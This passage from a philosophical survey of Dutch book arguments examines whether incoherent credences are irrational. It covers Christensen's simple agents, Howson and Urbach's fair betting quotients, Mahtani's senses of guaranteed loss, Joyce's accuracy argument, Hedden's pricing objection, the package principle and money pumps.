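This sum depends only on what the arrangement pays in each state, so a new description can't change it. Coherence therefore makes consistent valuation possible. It is harder to show that every incoherent agent values the same option inconsistently, and Vineberg's cases call that claim into question.

### Whether the reading is still pragmatic

On the inconsistent-valuation reading, the fault is in how the agent values the bets, and it doesn't depend on what the agent wants. The tickets could pay in dollars, hours off or holidays. Vineberg notes that it doesn't matter whether the agent refuses to bet or ends up with a sure gain, since the Dutch book reveals a problem with the agent's evaluations and not with their results. In Vineberg's view, an agent who finds each bet fair when the bets together guarantee a loss has a self-defeating system of evaluation.

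But these are still evaluations of things she might choose. In a passage Hájek quotes, Skyrms describes the laws of probability as "pragmatic consistency conditions" for evaluating betting arrangements. Armendt calls a divided mind an imperfection of pragmatic rationality. Neither claims to have found a conflict between credences considered apart from choice.

Ramsey wanted more than a demonstration of inconsistent preferences, because he described the laws of probability as an extension of formal logic to partial beliefs. Vineberg doubts that an inconsistency in preferences is close enough to logical inconsistency. If a man believes both that it will rain and that it won't, his beliefs can't both be true, and we can see this without knowing what he would pay for anything. If he instead has a credence of 0.6 in each, the conflict appears only when he uses those credences to value tickets.

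Hájek therefore calls the inconsistency "essentially preference-based", and reports Christensen's doubt that it reveals any epistemic irrationality. The Zen monk with no preferences could have credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. No ticket is worth anything to him, so he doesn't value any ticket in two ways, and neither Skyrms's argument nor Armendt's gives us a reason to fault his credences.

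## Inconsistency in the beliefs themselves

Defenders of the belief-consistency reading want to fault the Zen monk's credences too, just as we would fault someone for contradictory beliefs whether or not he wanted anything.

### A being without preferences

A follower of Ramsey could admit that credences don't always produce the matching preferences, and claim only that incoherent credences produce inconsistent preferences under ideal conditions. In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen answers this by imagining agents who have no preferences, some of whom are more confident of P than of "P or Q". On the Ramseyan view, the trouble with these agents' beliefs would be that they would lead to inconsistent preferences if conditions were ideal and the agents came to prefer anything. Christensen finds this strained. Someone who is more confident of rain than of "rain or snow" seems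 to have made a mistake about the weather, and we can see it without considering how she would bet.

In his later paper, Christensen defends the possibility of such agents by asking us to imagine someone who cares less and less about more and more things until he is indifferent to everything. It doesn't seem that this person would have lost all his beliefs along the way. For Christensen, beliefs come in degrees because our evidence justifies more confidence in some propositions than in others, and a being could respond to evidence in this way without having any use for the resulting degrees of belief.

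However, the example supports only part of probability theory. It relies on the rule that nobody should be more confident of P than of "P or Q", and credences can obey this rule while violating additivity. Squaring all of a coherent agent's credences, as in the illustration of Zynda's point, doesn't change their order, so she still obeys the rule. But if she started with 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, she now has 0.25 in each and 1 in "rain or no rain". If she has no preferences, it is much less obvious that anything is wrong with her beliefs. A defender of additivity needs an argument here, and Howson, Urbach and Christensen all base theirs on the Dutch book theorem.

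### Odds that cannot all be fair

Howson and Urbach give their argument in *Scientific Reasoning: The Bayesian Approach*. As Vineberg presents it, they identify an agent's credence with the betting quotient she regards as fair. She doesn't have to be willing to bet at that quotient, just as someone can think a house is fairly priced without wanting to buy it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain judges that $0.60 is a fair price for a $1 ticket on rain, meaning that it gives neither the buyer nor the seller an advantage.
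2. If a set of bets is certain to lose money for one side, the bets cannot all be fair.
3. If her credences are incoherent, some set of bets at the quotients she considers fair is certain to lose money for one side.
4. So she regards as fair a set of quotients that cannot all be fair.

In the rain example, anyone who buys both tickets at $0.60 loses $0.20 to the seller, so at least one of the two prices must be unfair, even if we don't know which. Similarly, if someone believes both that it will rain and that it won't, one of his beliefs must be false. This is a closer parallel with logic than Skyrms and Armendt offer, because it compares a set of judgments that can't all be correct with a set of beliefs that can't all be true.

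In "Bayes and Beyond" (1997), the philosopher Geoffrey Hellman also reformulated the argument so that it would not depend on utilities or preferences. Maher criticized Hellman's version, along with Howson and Urbach's and Christensen's, in a paper published the same year.

The weak point in Howson and Urbach's argument is the first step. Vineberg observes that an agent may not have the concept of a fair bet. Even if she has it, her credence and her judgment of fairness can differ. Suppose she has credence 0.5 in a sentence she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. She then knows that $0.50 isn't a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The ticket is either certain to pay $1 or certain to pay nothing, so the price must favor the buyer or the seller, although she can't tell which.

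Maher's objection concerns the word "advantage". Howson and Urbach treat it as a primitive notion, one they don't define in terms of anything else, so that they can explain fairness without mentioning preference or utility. Maher argues that this doesn't work, and Vineberg agrees that it is hard to see how to explain fairness without those notions. The difficulty appears when we try to say what an advantage is:

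- It might depend on how the bet turns out. But then every bet that someone wins gives the winner an advantage, and hardly any bets are fair.
- It might depend on objective chances. But suppose the agent knows that a coin is biased, with a 90% chance of landing on one side, and doesn't know which side. Her credence in heads is 0.5, and she knows that the fair price of a ticket on heads is either $0.90 or $0.10.
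- It might depend on the average payoff, weighted by the agent's own credences. This gives the right price in both of the awkward cases. But a payoff in dollars measures an advantage only if gaining a dollar is as good for someone as losing a dollar is bad, and that is a claim about what people value.

The third answer is the most natural, and it brings back the notion of value that the argument was supposed to avoid. The monk could still judge a bet fair between two other people who care about money, but this would be a further opinion about their interests, and he could have credences about the weather without forming it.

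### What a credence sanctions

In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen says that a credence "sanctions as fair" the odds that match it, meaning that it justifies the agent in evaluating a bet at those odds as fair, other things being equal. For example, a credence of 2/3 in a proposition sanctions odds of 2 to 1, at which the agent puts up $200 against the bookmaker's $100. Christensen's argument doesn't require her to judge that any bet is fair. She may fail to evaluate this one that way, and if she dislikes risk she may have good reason to refuse it.

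Christensen later set out the argument in four premises:

1. If an agent's credences violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at the matching odds is certain to lose her money.
2. An agent's credences sanction as fair bets at the matching odds.
3. Odds that are supposed to be fair are defective, taken together, if someone could use them to construct bets that are certain to lose the agent money.
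4. Beliefs are themselves defective if they sanction, one by one, odds that are defective when taken together.

So incoherent credences are defective. In the rain example, the agent's credences justify paying $0.60 for each ticket, but anyone who buys both at that price loses $0.20. The fault in the prices reflects a fault in her credences. Christensen adds that we can discover this fault by reasoning alone (a priori). If her credences were merely inaccurate, we would have to check the weather to find out. He concludes that the defect is internal to her beliefs, as it is when someone's full beliefs contradict each other.

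This argument avoids several of the objections to the other readings. It doesn't require bookies, because nobody has to place a bet. It doesn't define credences in terms of preferences. And since the second premise concerns justification, not causation, people whose credences fail to produce the matching prices aren't counterexamples.

### Maher's objection and the simple agent

Maher objected that Christensen hadn't said which other things have to be equal. Without a list, we can't tell whether the second premise is true. The vagueness also affects the fourth premise. The odds might be defective only because other things were not equal, in which case the beliefs might not be defective, since they justified the odds only if other things were equal.

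This can happen when one transaction changes the value of another. Suppose a hungry woman would pay $20 for a roast duck, but only $5 more for a second one. If two sellers each offer her a duck for $18, each offer is worth accepting by itself. If she accepts both, she pays $36 for $25 worth of dinner. Her loss is certain, but there is nothing wrong with her beliefs. Christensen, who also uses roast ducks as his example, calls this value interference and accepts that it refutes his fourth premise as he first stated it.

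Christensen therefore dropped the "other things being equal" clause and restricted the argument to what he calls simple agents. A simple agent values only money, and values every dollar equally. Christensen introduced this revision in 2001 and used it again in his 2004 book *Putting Logic in Its Place*. The revised premises are that a simple agent's credences sanction the matching odds, that odds are defective for him if they allow a set of bets logically guaranteed to lose him money, and that his beliefs are defective if they sanction such odds.

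The second premise becomes much more definite. If a simple agent has credence 2/3 in P, he should regard a bet as fair if it wins him $1 when P is true and loses him $2 when P is false, or if it costs him $100 when P is true and pays him $200 when P is false. A dislike of gambling or a shortage of cash can't interfere, because he has no attitude to gambling and values every dollar equally. For the same reason, one bet can't change the value of another. Maher also challenged Christensen to explain why bets that are fair individually should be fair together, and restricting the argument to simple agents is also part of Christensen's answer to that.

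Nobody is a simple agent, so the conclusion seems to apply to no one. Christensen replies that the simple agent is a diagnostic device. The agent's peculiar values let us see a defect in his credences, but Christensen sees no reason to think they created it, so the same credences should be defective in someone with more complicated values, or with none. Christensen says that having the bets pay in units of utility could make the argument more general, but he thinks it would be less persuasive because the premises would be harder to grasp.

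Schwarz's counterpart in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* serves a similar purpose, but unlike the counterpart, a simple agent cares about his total wealth and would refuse the last ticket. His refusal does not undermine Christensen's argument, which is about the bets his credences justify rather than the bets he makes.

### Whose defect is it?

A referee asked Christensen why we should conclude that incoherent credences are irrational in themselves, and not just that it is irrational for a simple agent to have them. Christensen answered that the basic defect in the simple agent is not in his preferences. Vineberg thinks Christensen hasn't justified this answer, because credences don't sanction bets on their own. Christensen himself says that if someone likes roast duck better than boiled turnips, believing a coin is fair doesn't justify him in staking a duck to win a turnip. The argument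 therefore shows a defect in the simple agent's credences and preferences taken together, but it doesn't rule out that the same credences would be fine with other preferences.

Christensen could argue by elimination that the fault must be in the credences, since caring only about money is odd but not irrational. Schwarz reasons this way about the counterpart. But two things can go badly together without either being faulty, like left and right shoes of different sizes.

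Whether an agent with squared credences can be Dutch booked depends on how she uses them to set prices. Suppose a simple agent has credence 0.25 in rain and 0.25 in no rain, and prices each ticket at the square root of her credence in dollars. She prices both tickets at $0.50, and no bookie can make a Dutch book against her with them. Christensen would have to say that her credences don't justify these prices, because a credence of 0.25 justifies a price of only $0.25. That is plausible, but it concerns how credences should combine with an interest in money to determine a price. Without an interest in money, the claim no longer applies, and we need some other reason to think that the credences were at fault.

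Vineberg still thinks that if an agent's credences are suitably connected to how she evaluates bets, incoherence in those credences is analogous to inconsistency among full beliefs. It doesn't matter which goods the agent prefers, so long as something can serve as the stakes. But to show that merely having incoherent credences is irrational, we would need a further argument that rationality requires this connection, and Vineberg sees little to suggest that it does. Without that argument, we have no reason yet to criticize the monk.

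### Support without proof

In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen aims to show that the probability axioms fit well with judgments people find plausible before learning any theory. He says his argument is nothing like a knock-down proof that incoherent beliefs are irrational.

For this to count as support, the judgments must not simply presuppose the axioms. A critic might say that we think a credence of 2/3 justifies odds of 2 to 1 only because we have already accepted expected utility theory, which assumes coherent credences. Christensen answers that someone could see the connection between her confidence and the odds while knowing so little about the laws of probability that she couldn't say even roughly how the probability of "P or Q" depends on the probabilities of P and Q. He allows that these judgments may come from some vague prior understanding of belief and decision,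 but thinks the same is true whenever we use particular cases to support a formal theory of reasoning.

In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, Christensen compares the Dutch book argument with his revised version of the representation theorem argument. The representation theorem argument applies to every ideally rational agent, but it needs preference axioms that some people reject. The Dutch book argument doesn't need those axioms, but it applies directly only to simple agents. Christensen expects reasonable people to differ in how persuasive they find each argument, and thinks "interesting and non-question-begging intuitive support" may be the best we can hope for in arguing about basic principles of rationality.

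Because the argument offers only intuitive support, Vineberg's objection is less damaging, though it still has some force. The argument can rely on the intuition that the simple agent's credences are what is wrong with him, but a reader who doesn't already have that intuition is unlikely to get it from the premises.

### What makes a loss guaranteed

The premises also refer to a "guaranteed" or "certain" loss. Mahtani's *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* shows that this can mean several things, each of which gives a different version of the Dutch book theorem. Her main example involves Eric Blair, who wrote as George Orwell. The table lists some of the meanings she distinguishes.

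| A loss is guaranteed if it occurs | Someone open to a Dutch book in this sense |
|---|---|
| in every metaphysically possible world | A reader with credence 0.9 that Orwell is Blair |
| in every epistemically possible world | Someone with credence 0.9 in "rain or no rain", but perhaps not the reader |
| in every world where the agent has her actual credences | Someone who is unsure what her own credences are |
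| under every interpretation of the non-logical words | Someone with credence 0.9 in "rain or no rain", but not the reader |

On the standard philosophical account of names, Orwell could not have been anyone but Blair, so the reader who sells a $1 ticket on "Orwell is Blair" for $0.90 loses ten cents in every metaphysically possible world. This repeats the water example, and few people would call the reader irrational. The reader may avoid the loss in some epistemically possible worlds, which are roughly the ways the world might be for all someone knows.

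The version that considers only worlds where the agent has her actual credences comes from the story about the bookie, who needs to know only those credences. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in P, but is only 90% sure that this is her credence. She will sell for $0.90 a ticket that pays $1 if her credence in P is 0.5. She loses ten cents in every world where she has her actual credences, so under this version an agent who is uncertain of her own credences is open to a Dutch book. But a bookie who offers her this bet on purpose knows that her credence in P is 0.5, and she isn't certain of that herself.

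The last version in the table is Mahtani's own earlier proposal, which she illustrates with Alan. He has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all whales are mammals, so he will pay £1.10 for two tickets that return £1 between them. He would lose £0.10 even if "whale" meant surgeon and "mammal" meant author, because exactly one of the two sentences would still be true.

Mahtani also considers changing how we settle a bet in each world. In one possible world, Blair never became an author, and another man wrote *Animal Farm* under the name "George Orwell". If we discovered that our own world was like this, we should conclude that Orwell was not Blair. Following the philosopher David Chalmers, she says that this world verifies "Orwell is not Blair", even though the sentence isn't true of it on the standard account of names. If we settle bets by what a world verifies, the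 reader wins her bet there, so her loss is no longer guaranteed.

Anyone who wants to infer irrationality from a guaranteed loss has to decide how to treat these versions. Mahtani considers three options and rejects them all.

One option is to combine the versions. If being open to a Dutch book in any of these senses is irrational, almost everyone is irrational, because anyone who is less than certain of even one truth is open to a Dutch book when we consider only the actual world. Nobody is irrational if irrationality requires being open to a Dutch book in every sense.

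We could also accept the inference for every version and say that each defines its own kind of irrationality. But the reader who doubts that Orwell is Blair would then be irrational in one of these senses, and Mahtani thinks the word "irrational" would lose its meaning.

The remaining option is to choose the one correct version. Mahtani objects that we tend to choose by looking at which people each version condemns. We reject the metaphysical version because the reader seems reasonable, and adjust the others until they condemn only people who seem irrational. But someone who doubts that incoherence is irrational can then ask why we chose a version that condemns incoherent people. Mahtani concludes that Dutch book theorems can't justify any principle of rationality. She allows that the concepts of being rational and being safe from a Dutch book might help to define each other, but then there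 would be no direct argument from one to the other.

A defender could try to choose a version on grounds other than its verdicts. In a 2020 book on these arguments, Richard Pettigrew proposed that the relevant loss is one that occurs in every world epistemically possible for the agent. Vineberg credits this proposal with not faulting people who are unsure of some metaphysical truths, but thinks it leaves open what epistemic rationality is and how closely it corresponds to avoiding a Dutch book.

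Pettigrew's version has a rationale that doesn't depend on which agents it finds at fault. If the fault is supposed to be internal to the agent, it should show up from her own point of view, and the worlds she can't rule out make up that point of view. This partly answers Mahtani, but it may also weaken the conclusion. Suppose an agent hasn't worked out that a sentence with 100 parts is a tautology. If a world in which it is false counts as possible for her, she can have credence 0.9 in it without being open to a guaranteed loss, although she violates the normalization axiom. To recover that axiom, the defender has to say that such worlds are not possible for her. That requires a standard of what she ought to have worked out, which is close to what the argument was supposed to establish.

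### Dropping the bets

Joyce's accuracy argument replaces the loss of money with a loss of accuracy, so it involves no bets. It also applies to the monk, because his credences can be close to the truth or far from it whether or not he cares.

We can see how the argument works by plotting the credences in the rain example on a graph, with credence in rain on the horizontal axis and credence in no rain on the vertical axis. If it rains, the perfectly accurate credences are at the point (1, 0). If it doesn't, they are at (0, 1). The coherent credences are the points on the straight line between these two corners. The agent's credences are at (0.6, 0.6), which is off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from her credences to either corner is the squared distance to the line plus the squared distance from there to the corner:

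0.52 = 0.02 + 0.50.

Moving to the line lowers her inaccuracy by 0.02 whether or not it rains. Joyce's theorem extends this result to larger sets of propositions and to other ways of measuring distance that meet his conditions.

Normalization is even simpler. Mahtani notes that if an agent has credence 0.9 in a tautology, the squared distance from the truth is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and raising the credence to 1 reduces the distance to zero in every possible case.

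Instead of assumptions about bets, the argument needs an assumption about how to measure inaccuracy. A seemingly natural measure adds up the differences between credences and truth values without squaring them. On this measure, the agent's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have an inaccuracy of 1 whatever the weather, and so do credences of 0.5 and 0.5, so she gains nothing by moving from the first pair to the second. With three horses in a race, the plain measure favors incoherence. An agent with credence 1/3 in each horse has an inaccuracy of 4/3 whichever horse wins, while one who is certain that each of the three will lose has an inaccuracy of 1. If we square the differences, the totals are 2/3 and 1, and the coherent agent does better. Joyce's conditions exclude the plain measure, so anyone who accepts his conclusion has to accept those conditions without relying on the fact that they favor coherence.

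The argument also assumes that it is irrational to have credences that are less accurate than some alternative in every possible case. But accuracy may not be the only epistemic virtue, and Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson (2012) raised the worry that it could conflict with following the evidence. Suppose a reliable forecast supports a credence of 0.6 in rain, and an agent has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. The coherent credences that are certain to be more accurate than hers, measured by squared distance, all put rain between about 0.49 and 0.51, so she can't adopt any of them without departing from the forecast. The natural correction is to lower her credence in no rain to 0.4, but that makes her less accurate if it doesn't rain, though more accurate if it does. A defender of the accuracy argument can say that it was only meant to show that her present credences are faulty,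 not which credences should replace them. But someone who thinks that the evidence comes first will still ask why it is a fault to have credences that are certain to be less accurate than ones the agent shouldn't adopt.

Mahtani's problem also remains, because "certain to be more accurate" is as ambiguous as "certain to lose". If Orwell could not have been anyone but Blair, raising her credence that Orwell is Blair from 0.9 to 1 would make the reader more accurate in every metaphysically possible world, but that doesn't make her doubt irrational.

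## Two assumptions that every version needs

Unlike Joyce's accuracy argument, Dutch book arguments rely on two assumptions about prices. One is that an agent's betting quotient equals her credence. The other is the package principle, that bets that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together. If either assumption is false, an incoherent agent may be able to avoid a sure loss.

### When the price differs from the credence

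Brian Hedden questions the price assumption in "Incoherence without Exploitability" (2013). He thinks that an agent should value a bet by its average payoff, weighted by her credences, even if they are incoherent. Suppose the agent in the rain example does this. If she buys the ticket on rain at price *x*, she gains 1 − *x* if it rains and loses *x* if it doesn't. She has credence 0.6 in each, so the purchase is worth

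0.6(1 − *x*) − 0.6*x* = 0.6 − 1.2*x*.

This is zero when *x* is 0.5. At $0.60 the purchase is worth −$0.12 to her, so she turns it down. The same goes for the ticket on no rain. She will pay at most $0.50 for each ticket, or $1 for the pair, and she gets $1 back.

No other set of bets on the weather can guarantee her a loss either. A bet that brings her *a* dollars if it rains and *b* dollars if it doesn't is worth 0.6*a* + 0.6*b* to her, so she accepts it only if *a* + *b* is at least zero. The same is true of the totals for any set of bets she accepts, so she can't lose in both kinds of weather.

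The usual price of $0.60 comes from multiplying the $1 prize by 0.6 and counting the price once, as a certain cost. If an agent's credences in rain and no rain add up to 1, Hedden's calculation also counts the price once. Here they add up to 1.2, so it counts the price 1.2 times. In general, his rule makes the fair price of a $1 ticket on A

credence in A ÷ (credence in A + credence in not-A),

which equals her credence in A only if the two credences add up to 1 (or her credence in A is zero). Hedden calls this condition Negation Coherence. It follows from normalization and additivity, which the Dutch book argument is supposed to establish, so he objects that the argument can't take it for granted. Vineberg agrees that the premise connecting credences to prices presupposes a significant part of the conclusion.

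The argument isn't completely circular, because an agent can satisfy Negation Coherence and still violate additivity. Some agents who violate Negation Coherence are also still exploitable. In *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, Wroński and Godziszewski (2017) determine which agents avoid exploitation by checking whether the prices given by Hedden's rule obey the probability axioms. In one of their examples, recast here as a horse race, an agent has credence 1/3 that each of three horses will win, but only 1/2 that the winner will be one of any given two. Her credences in the three horses add up to 1, but her price for a $1 ticket on each horse is 1/3 divided by (1/3 + 1/2), or $0.40. She therefore pays $1.20 for three tickets that together return $1.

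### Two rules for setting prices

A defender of the usual price might use Rabinowicz's point that expected utility theory assumes coherent credences. Hedden answers that the expected utility formula still gives a number when credences are incoherent, and that weighing outcomes by one's confidence in them seems reasonable even then.

Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, finds that intuition doesn't consistently favor either rule. Suppose someone has credence 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation. If her maximum price must match her credence, she has to pay £98 for a ticket that pays £100 if the proposition is true. She then stands to gain £2 or lose £98, although she is equally confident of both. Hedden's limit of £50 seems much more sensible.

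But suppose Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it will stay dry, while Dima's credence in rain is 0.01 and Esther's is 0.99. Under Hedden's rule, dry weather has no weight for either of them, so both should pay anything up to £100 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains. Pettigrew thinks it is surely reasonable for Dima to refuse to pay £99.

Pettigrew therefore suggests that a rational agent may follow either rule. The agent in the rain example is then permitted, though not required, to pay $0.60 for each ticket. This is enough for a Dutch book argument if credences are irrational whenever they permit a sure loss. He considers that premise about as plausible as the usual one, but he doubts the permissive rule enough to look for an argument that doesn't need it.

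### Choosing the worse option

That argument replaces the Dutch book with a single bad choice. We can illustrate it by supposing that the agent in the rain example is certain that it will either rain or not. She can choose between

- $1.10 whatever the weather, and
- $1.00 if it rains and $0.95 if it doesn't.

The first option is certain to pay $1.10, so she values it at $1.10. She values the second at 0.6 × $1.00 + 0.6 × $0.95, or $1.17. Hedden's rule therefore leads her to choose the second option, which pays less whatever the weather.

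Pettigrew proves that agents who follow this rule can avoid all such choices only if their credences are a coherent set multiplied by a single number, greater than 0 and no greater than 1. For example, credences of 0.54 in rain, 0.36 in no rain and 0.9 in "rain or no rain" are the coherent credences 0.6, 0.4 and 1 multiplied by 0.9. Someone with these credences makes the same choices as someone with the coherent ones, so we cannot tell from her choices between options that she has made a mistake.

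Pettigrew appeals to the judgment about Dima to show that this agent is irrational. He says that if an agent has credence 0 in a proposition's negation, her price should equal her credence. The agent with scaled credences should then be willing to sell a ticket on "rain or no rain" for $0.90, which would lose her ten cents. This completes the argument, but only by bringing back the price assumption for the one case where Hedden's rule doesn't give the result Pettigrew needs.

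The argument also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If she considers rain and dry weather separately, the certain $1.10 is worth 0.6 × $1.10 + 0.6 × $1.10, or $1.32, and she makes the right choice. Pettigrew gives a similar example and infers that a rule that can give two answers should only specify what is permitted. Hedden keeps the rule as a requirement and says credences are irrational if they make the rule require incompatible choices. His reply gives a reason to criticize some incoherent agents even if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

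An agent could also value bets in another way. Pruss (2019) imagines someone with credence 0.01 in heads, 0.01 in tails and 1 in "heads or tails". She values a certain $100 at $100. But if we add one cent to the payoff on tails and weight each payoff by her credence in that outcome, the value falls to about $2. Pruss's alternative, the level set method, starts with the amount she is certain to receive and adds each further amount weighted by her credence that she will receive it. The extra cent then adds a hundredth of a cent to the value.

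In the rain example, this method values the option that pays $1.00 or $0.95 at $0.95 + 0.6 × $0.05 = $0.98, so the agent takes the $1.10. The method never favors an option that pays less in every case, as long as she is certain of tautologies and never more confident of P than of "P or Q". So Pettigrew's argument shows that incoherent credences lead to bad choices when an agent uses them in a particular way, as Hedden said of the original argument.

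### Three fair sales that make a bad deal

The package principle can fail even if every credence equals the corresponding price. Suppose a bag contains one ball, which is red, green or blue. An agent has credence 1/4 in each color and 3/4 in the negation of each. These credences satisfy Negation Coherence, so Hedden's rule gives the usual prices, and the agent considers $0.25 a fair price for a $1 ticket on each color. A bookie buys one ticket on each color from her. She receives $0.75 and pays out $1, so she loses $0.25 whatever the color.

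But if the bookie proposes the three sales as one deal, she can see that it amounts to giving him $0.25, and she refuses. She also refuses to sell just the red and green tickets together. That deal brings in $0.50, and she has to pay out $1 unless the ball is blue. She is 3/4 confident that it isn't blue, so the deal is worth

3/4 × (−$0.50) + 1/4 × $0.50 = −$0.25.

She thus considers the sale of either ticket fair and the sale of both a bad deal.

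The example needs at least three possibilities. An agent who prices the tickets on rain and no rain at $0.60 each has in effect set two prices for one bet, and we can see that conflict without adding any bets together. The agent with the colored ball has no such conflict, because selling a ticket on red for $0.25 has the same results as buying a ticket on "not red" for $0.75, which is also her price for that ticket.

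### Schick's objection and Armendt's answer

Frederic Schick made the objection prominent in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986), and Henry Kyburg had raised it earlier. They denied that the value of several bets must be the sum of their separate values. Armendt identifies the gap by writing out what additivity requires. For the red and green tickets, these three amounts have to be equal:

1. the price of the red ticket plus the price of the green ticket, each considered alone
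2. the price of the two tickets together
3. the price of a single ticket on "red or green"

The two tickets together are the same option as the single ticket, as with Skyrms's horse-race contracts, and the agent with the colored ball consistently prices that option at $0.75. But the agent's separate prices for the two tickets add up to only $0.50, and consistent valuation doesn't obviously rule that out.

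Armendt replies mainly by considering why the value of a set of bets might differ from the sum of their individual values. In his example, a man has $2. The bus home costs $1, and he would prefer a $6 taxi. He is willing to stake $1 on a die landing on 6 if he can win $6, and he would make the same bet on 5. But he won't make both bets, because if he loses both he will have to walk. Armendt answers that a dollar amount leaves out some of what is at stake, including the walk, and that the bets should pay in units of value.

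Even then, someone might say that two losses together are worse for the bettor than the sum of each. Armendt points out that doubling the stake on a single bet should then bother him too, which conflicts with the assumption that his betting quotient is the same for all stakes. Armendt defends that assumption because he thinks belief doesn't vary with what is at risk. A sailor who might lose his boat is more careful about a possible storm than someone who might have to carry an umbrella, but he needn't consider the storm more likely. On this view, a critic who denies additivity for such reasons is rejecting the argument's whole conception of belief, not finding a fallacy in the argument.

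This reply covers sets of bets that a buyer values at less than the sum of their parts. The agent with the colored ball values the set at more than the sum, since she would pay $0.25 for each of two tickets and $0.75 for the pair. Armendt acknowledges that his point about stakes doesn't apply here. He thinks plausible examples are harder to find, though one is a person who pays more for a broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that cover the same risks. He thinks that unless such cases are pervasive, the objection is weak against an argument he offers as an illustration.

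That may be fair if we are asking what ordinary people value. But the agent with the colored ball has no unusual attitude to money or risk. She values the pair more highly because she is 3/4 confident of "red or green" and only 1/4 confident of each color. Her credences violate additivity, so the values she assigns to bets using those credences violate it too. If the package principle fails for her, the reason is the same incoherence that the argument is supposed to show is irrational.

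### Why utilities do not settle the matter

The package principle holds for a coherent agent who values bets by their expected payoff. Wroński and Godziszewski show that applying this result without assuming coherence leads to the false conclusion that nobody can ever be Dutch booked. If a fair bet is one with an expected value of zero, and expected values always add up, then any set of fair bets is fair.

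It is therefore hard to avoid Patrick Maher's criticism that the package principle is a substantive premise, which defenders of the argument have to justify. Vineberg also cites him for the point that even if maximizing expected utility commits an incoherent agent to bets that lead to a sure loss, it doesn't follow that being committed to them is irrational.

One common reply is to have the bets pay in utility. This helps with the man who wants to get home, but not with the colored ball. Even if every dollar is worth the same to the agent in the ball example, so that dollars already work as units of utility, she still refuses to sell the tickets together. To rule out her valuations, we need all of expected utility theory, in which credences are additive as well as payoffs.

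A representation theorem can supply that, but only for agents whose preferences obey its axioms. Armendt notes that theorists choose some of these axioms partly because they lead to expected utility. He quotes Richard Jeffrey's remark that one of his own axioms "is there because we need it." Someone who doubts that values must add up can doubt the axiom too. If she accepts all the axioms, she no longer needs the Dutch book. Armendt still thinks the two arguments can support each other, because the betting story gives us a reason to interpret the theorem's probabilities as degrees of belief.

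An agent who rejects the package principle may need to know which offers are coming. Pruss (2020) found that someone who uses the level set method and makes a series of choices without knowing the later ones can end up worse off in every case than if she had chosen differently. He suspected that this problem arises whenever credences violate additivity. If she knows all the offers in advance, he says, she can work out the best overall sequence of choices and stick to it. He regards not knowing them as rather artificial, but people often have to buy one thing before they know what else they will be offered.

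### What each reading loses

On the pragmatic reading, there is nothing wrong with the credences in the rain example if the agent pays only $0.50 for each ticket. A defender can point instead to the choice between $1.10 and the smaller payoffs. The agent gives up at least ten cents there, but only if she values options in a way that leads her to take the smaller payoffs. Without the package principle, the agent with the colored ball loses money only if she sells the tickets one at a time and ignores what she has already sold.

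For an operationalist who defines credences as prices, the price assumption is true by definition. He would say that an agent who pays $0.50 for each rain ticket has credences of 0.5 and 0.5, so she was never incoherent. But he still needs the package principle. De Finetti's rules include it, because the opponent can set stakes on several propositions at once and the agent has to accept them all. If we measured each price separately, we would get $0.25 for each color every time, and the sure loss would no longer show that the measurements conflict.

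The inconsistent-valuation reading holds up better, although the original argument for it doesn't. If the agent in the rain example prices each ticket at $0.50, a coin toss that gives her one of the two tickets is worth $0.50 to her however she works it out, so Skyrms's argument doesn't reveal a conflict. But if she uses Hedden's rule, she values the same option, a certain dollar, at $1 when she considers it as a whole and at $1.20 when she considers rain and dry weather separately. She can avoid this conflict by always dividing up the possibilities in the same way, and then it is less clear what Armendt could object to.

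Skyrms's method also works without the package principle. Suppose the agent with the colored ball receives one of her three $1 tickets, chosen by rolling a fair die. She values each ticket at $0.25, so she values the gift at $0.25 whichever ticket it is. But whatever the color of the ball, she has a one-in-three chance of receiving the winning ticket, so she also values the gift at about $0.33. She therefore gives the same gift two different values, and we haven't added the prices of any bets.

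The belief-consistency reading needs both assumptions, and Hedden says his objection applies to it too. Howson and Urbach's argument fails in the rain example if the agent considers $0.50 a fair price for each ticket, because both prices can be fair. Christensen says a credence of 2/3 justifies odds of 2 to 1, but this is plausible only if the agent has credence 1/3 in the negation. If she has credence 2/3 in the negation too, her credences give her no obvious reason to stake $200 against $100.

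Howson and Urbach also rely on the package principle when they assume that bets can't all be fair if together they are certain to lose money for one side. Christensen tries to avoid trouble by restricting his argument to simple agents, but the agent with the colored ball can be simple. Bets can affect each other's value even for someone who cares only about money. In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, Schwarz imagines an agent who has already made a large bet that she will buy no more bets that day, so buying another would make her lose the first.

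Christensen could insist that credences are defective if they justify three sales separately but not together. Many people will agree that someone with credence 1/4 in each of three colors, one of which must be correct, is not confident enough in at least one of them. But a critic who rejects the package principle will ask for a reason, and the sure loss doesn't provide one. Hedden concludes that if people can have incoherent credences at all, we have to accept some of the rules against them because they are plausible in themselves, without a compelling argument.

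## Money pumps under the two readings

Money-pump arguments don't need the assumption that prices match credences, because they start from preferences. The candidate in the dean's office prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate professorship (B), B to the assistant professorship (C), and C to A, and each trade follows directly from one of these preferences. But the argument still relies on something like the package principle. If the dean offered the three trades as a single deal, the candidate would see that it amounts to giving away $60 and refuse. So, as with the rain tickets, we can ask whether the $60 loss is what is wrong with his preferences or only reveals a fault they already have.

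### A cycle without a pump

Suppose the dean offers the candidate all three contracts and tells him to take one. He prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, so whichever he takes, he prefers another he could have had. Rabinowicz reports that Isaac Levi thought this was what made cyclic preferences irrational, and saw no need for money pumps. *Money-Pump Arguments* finds a similar argument in a 1964 paper by Tullock.

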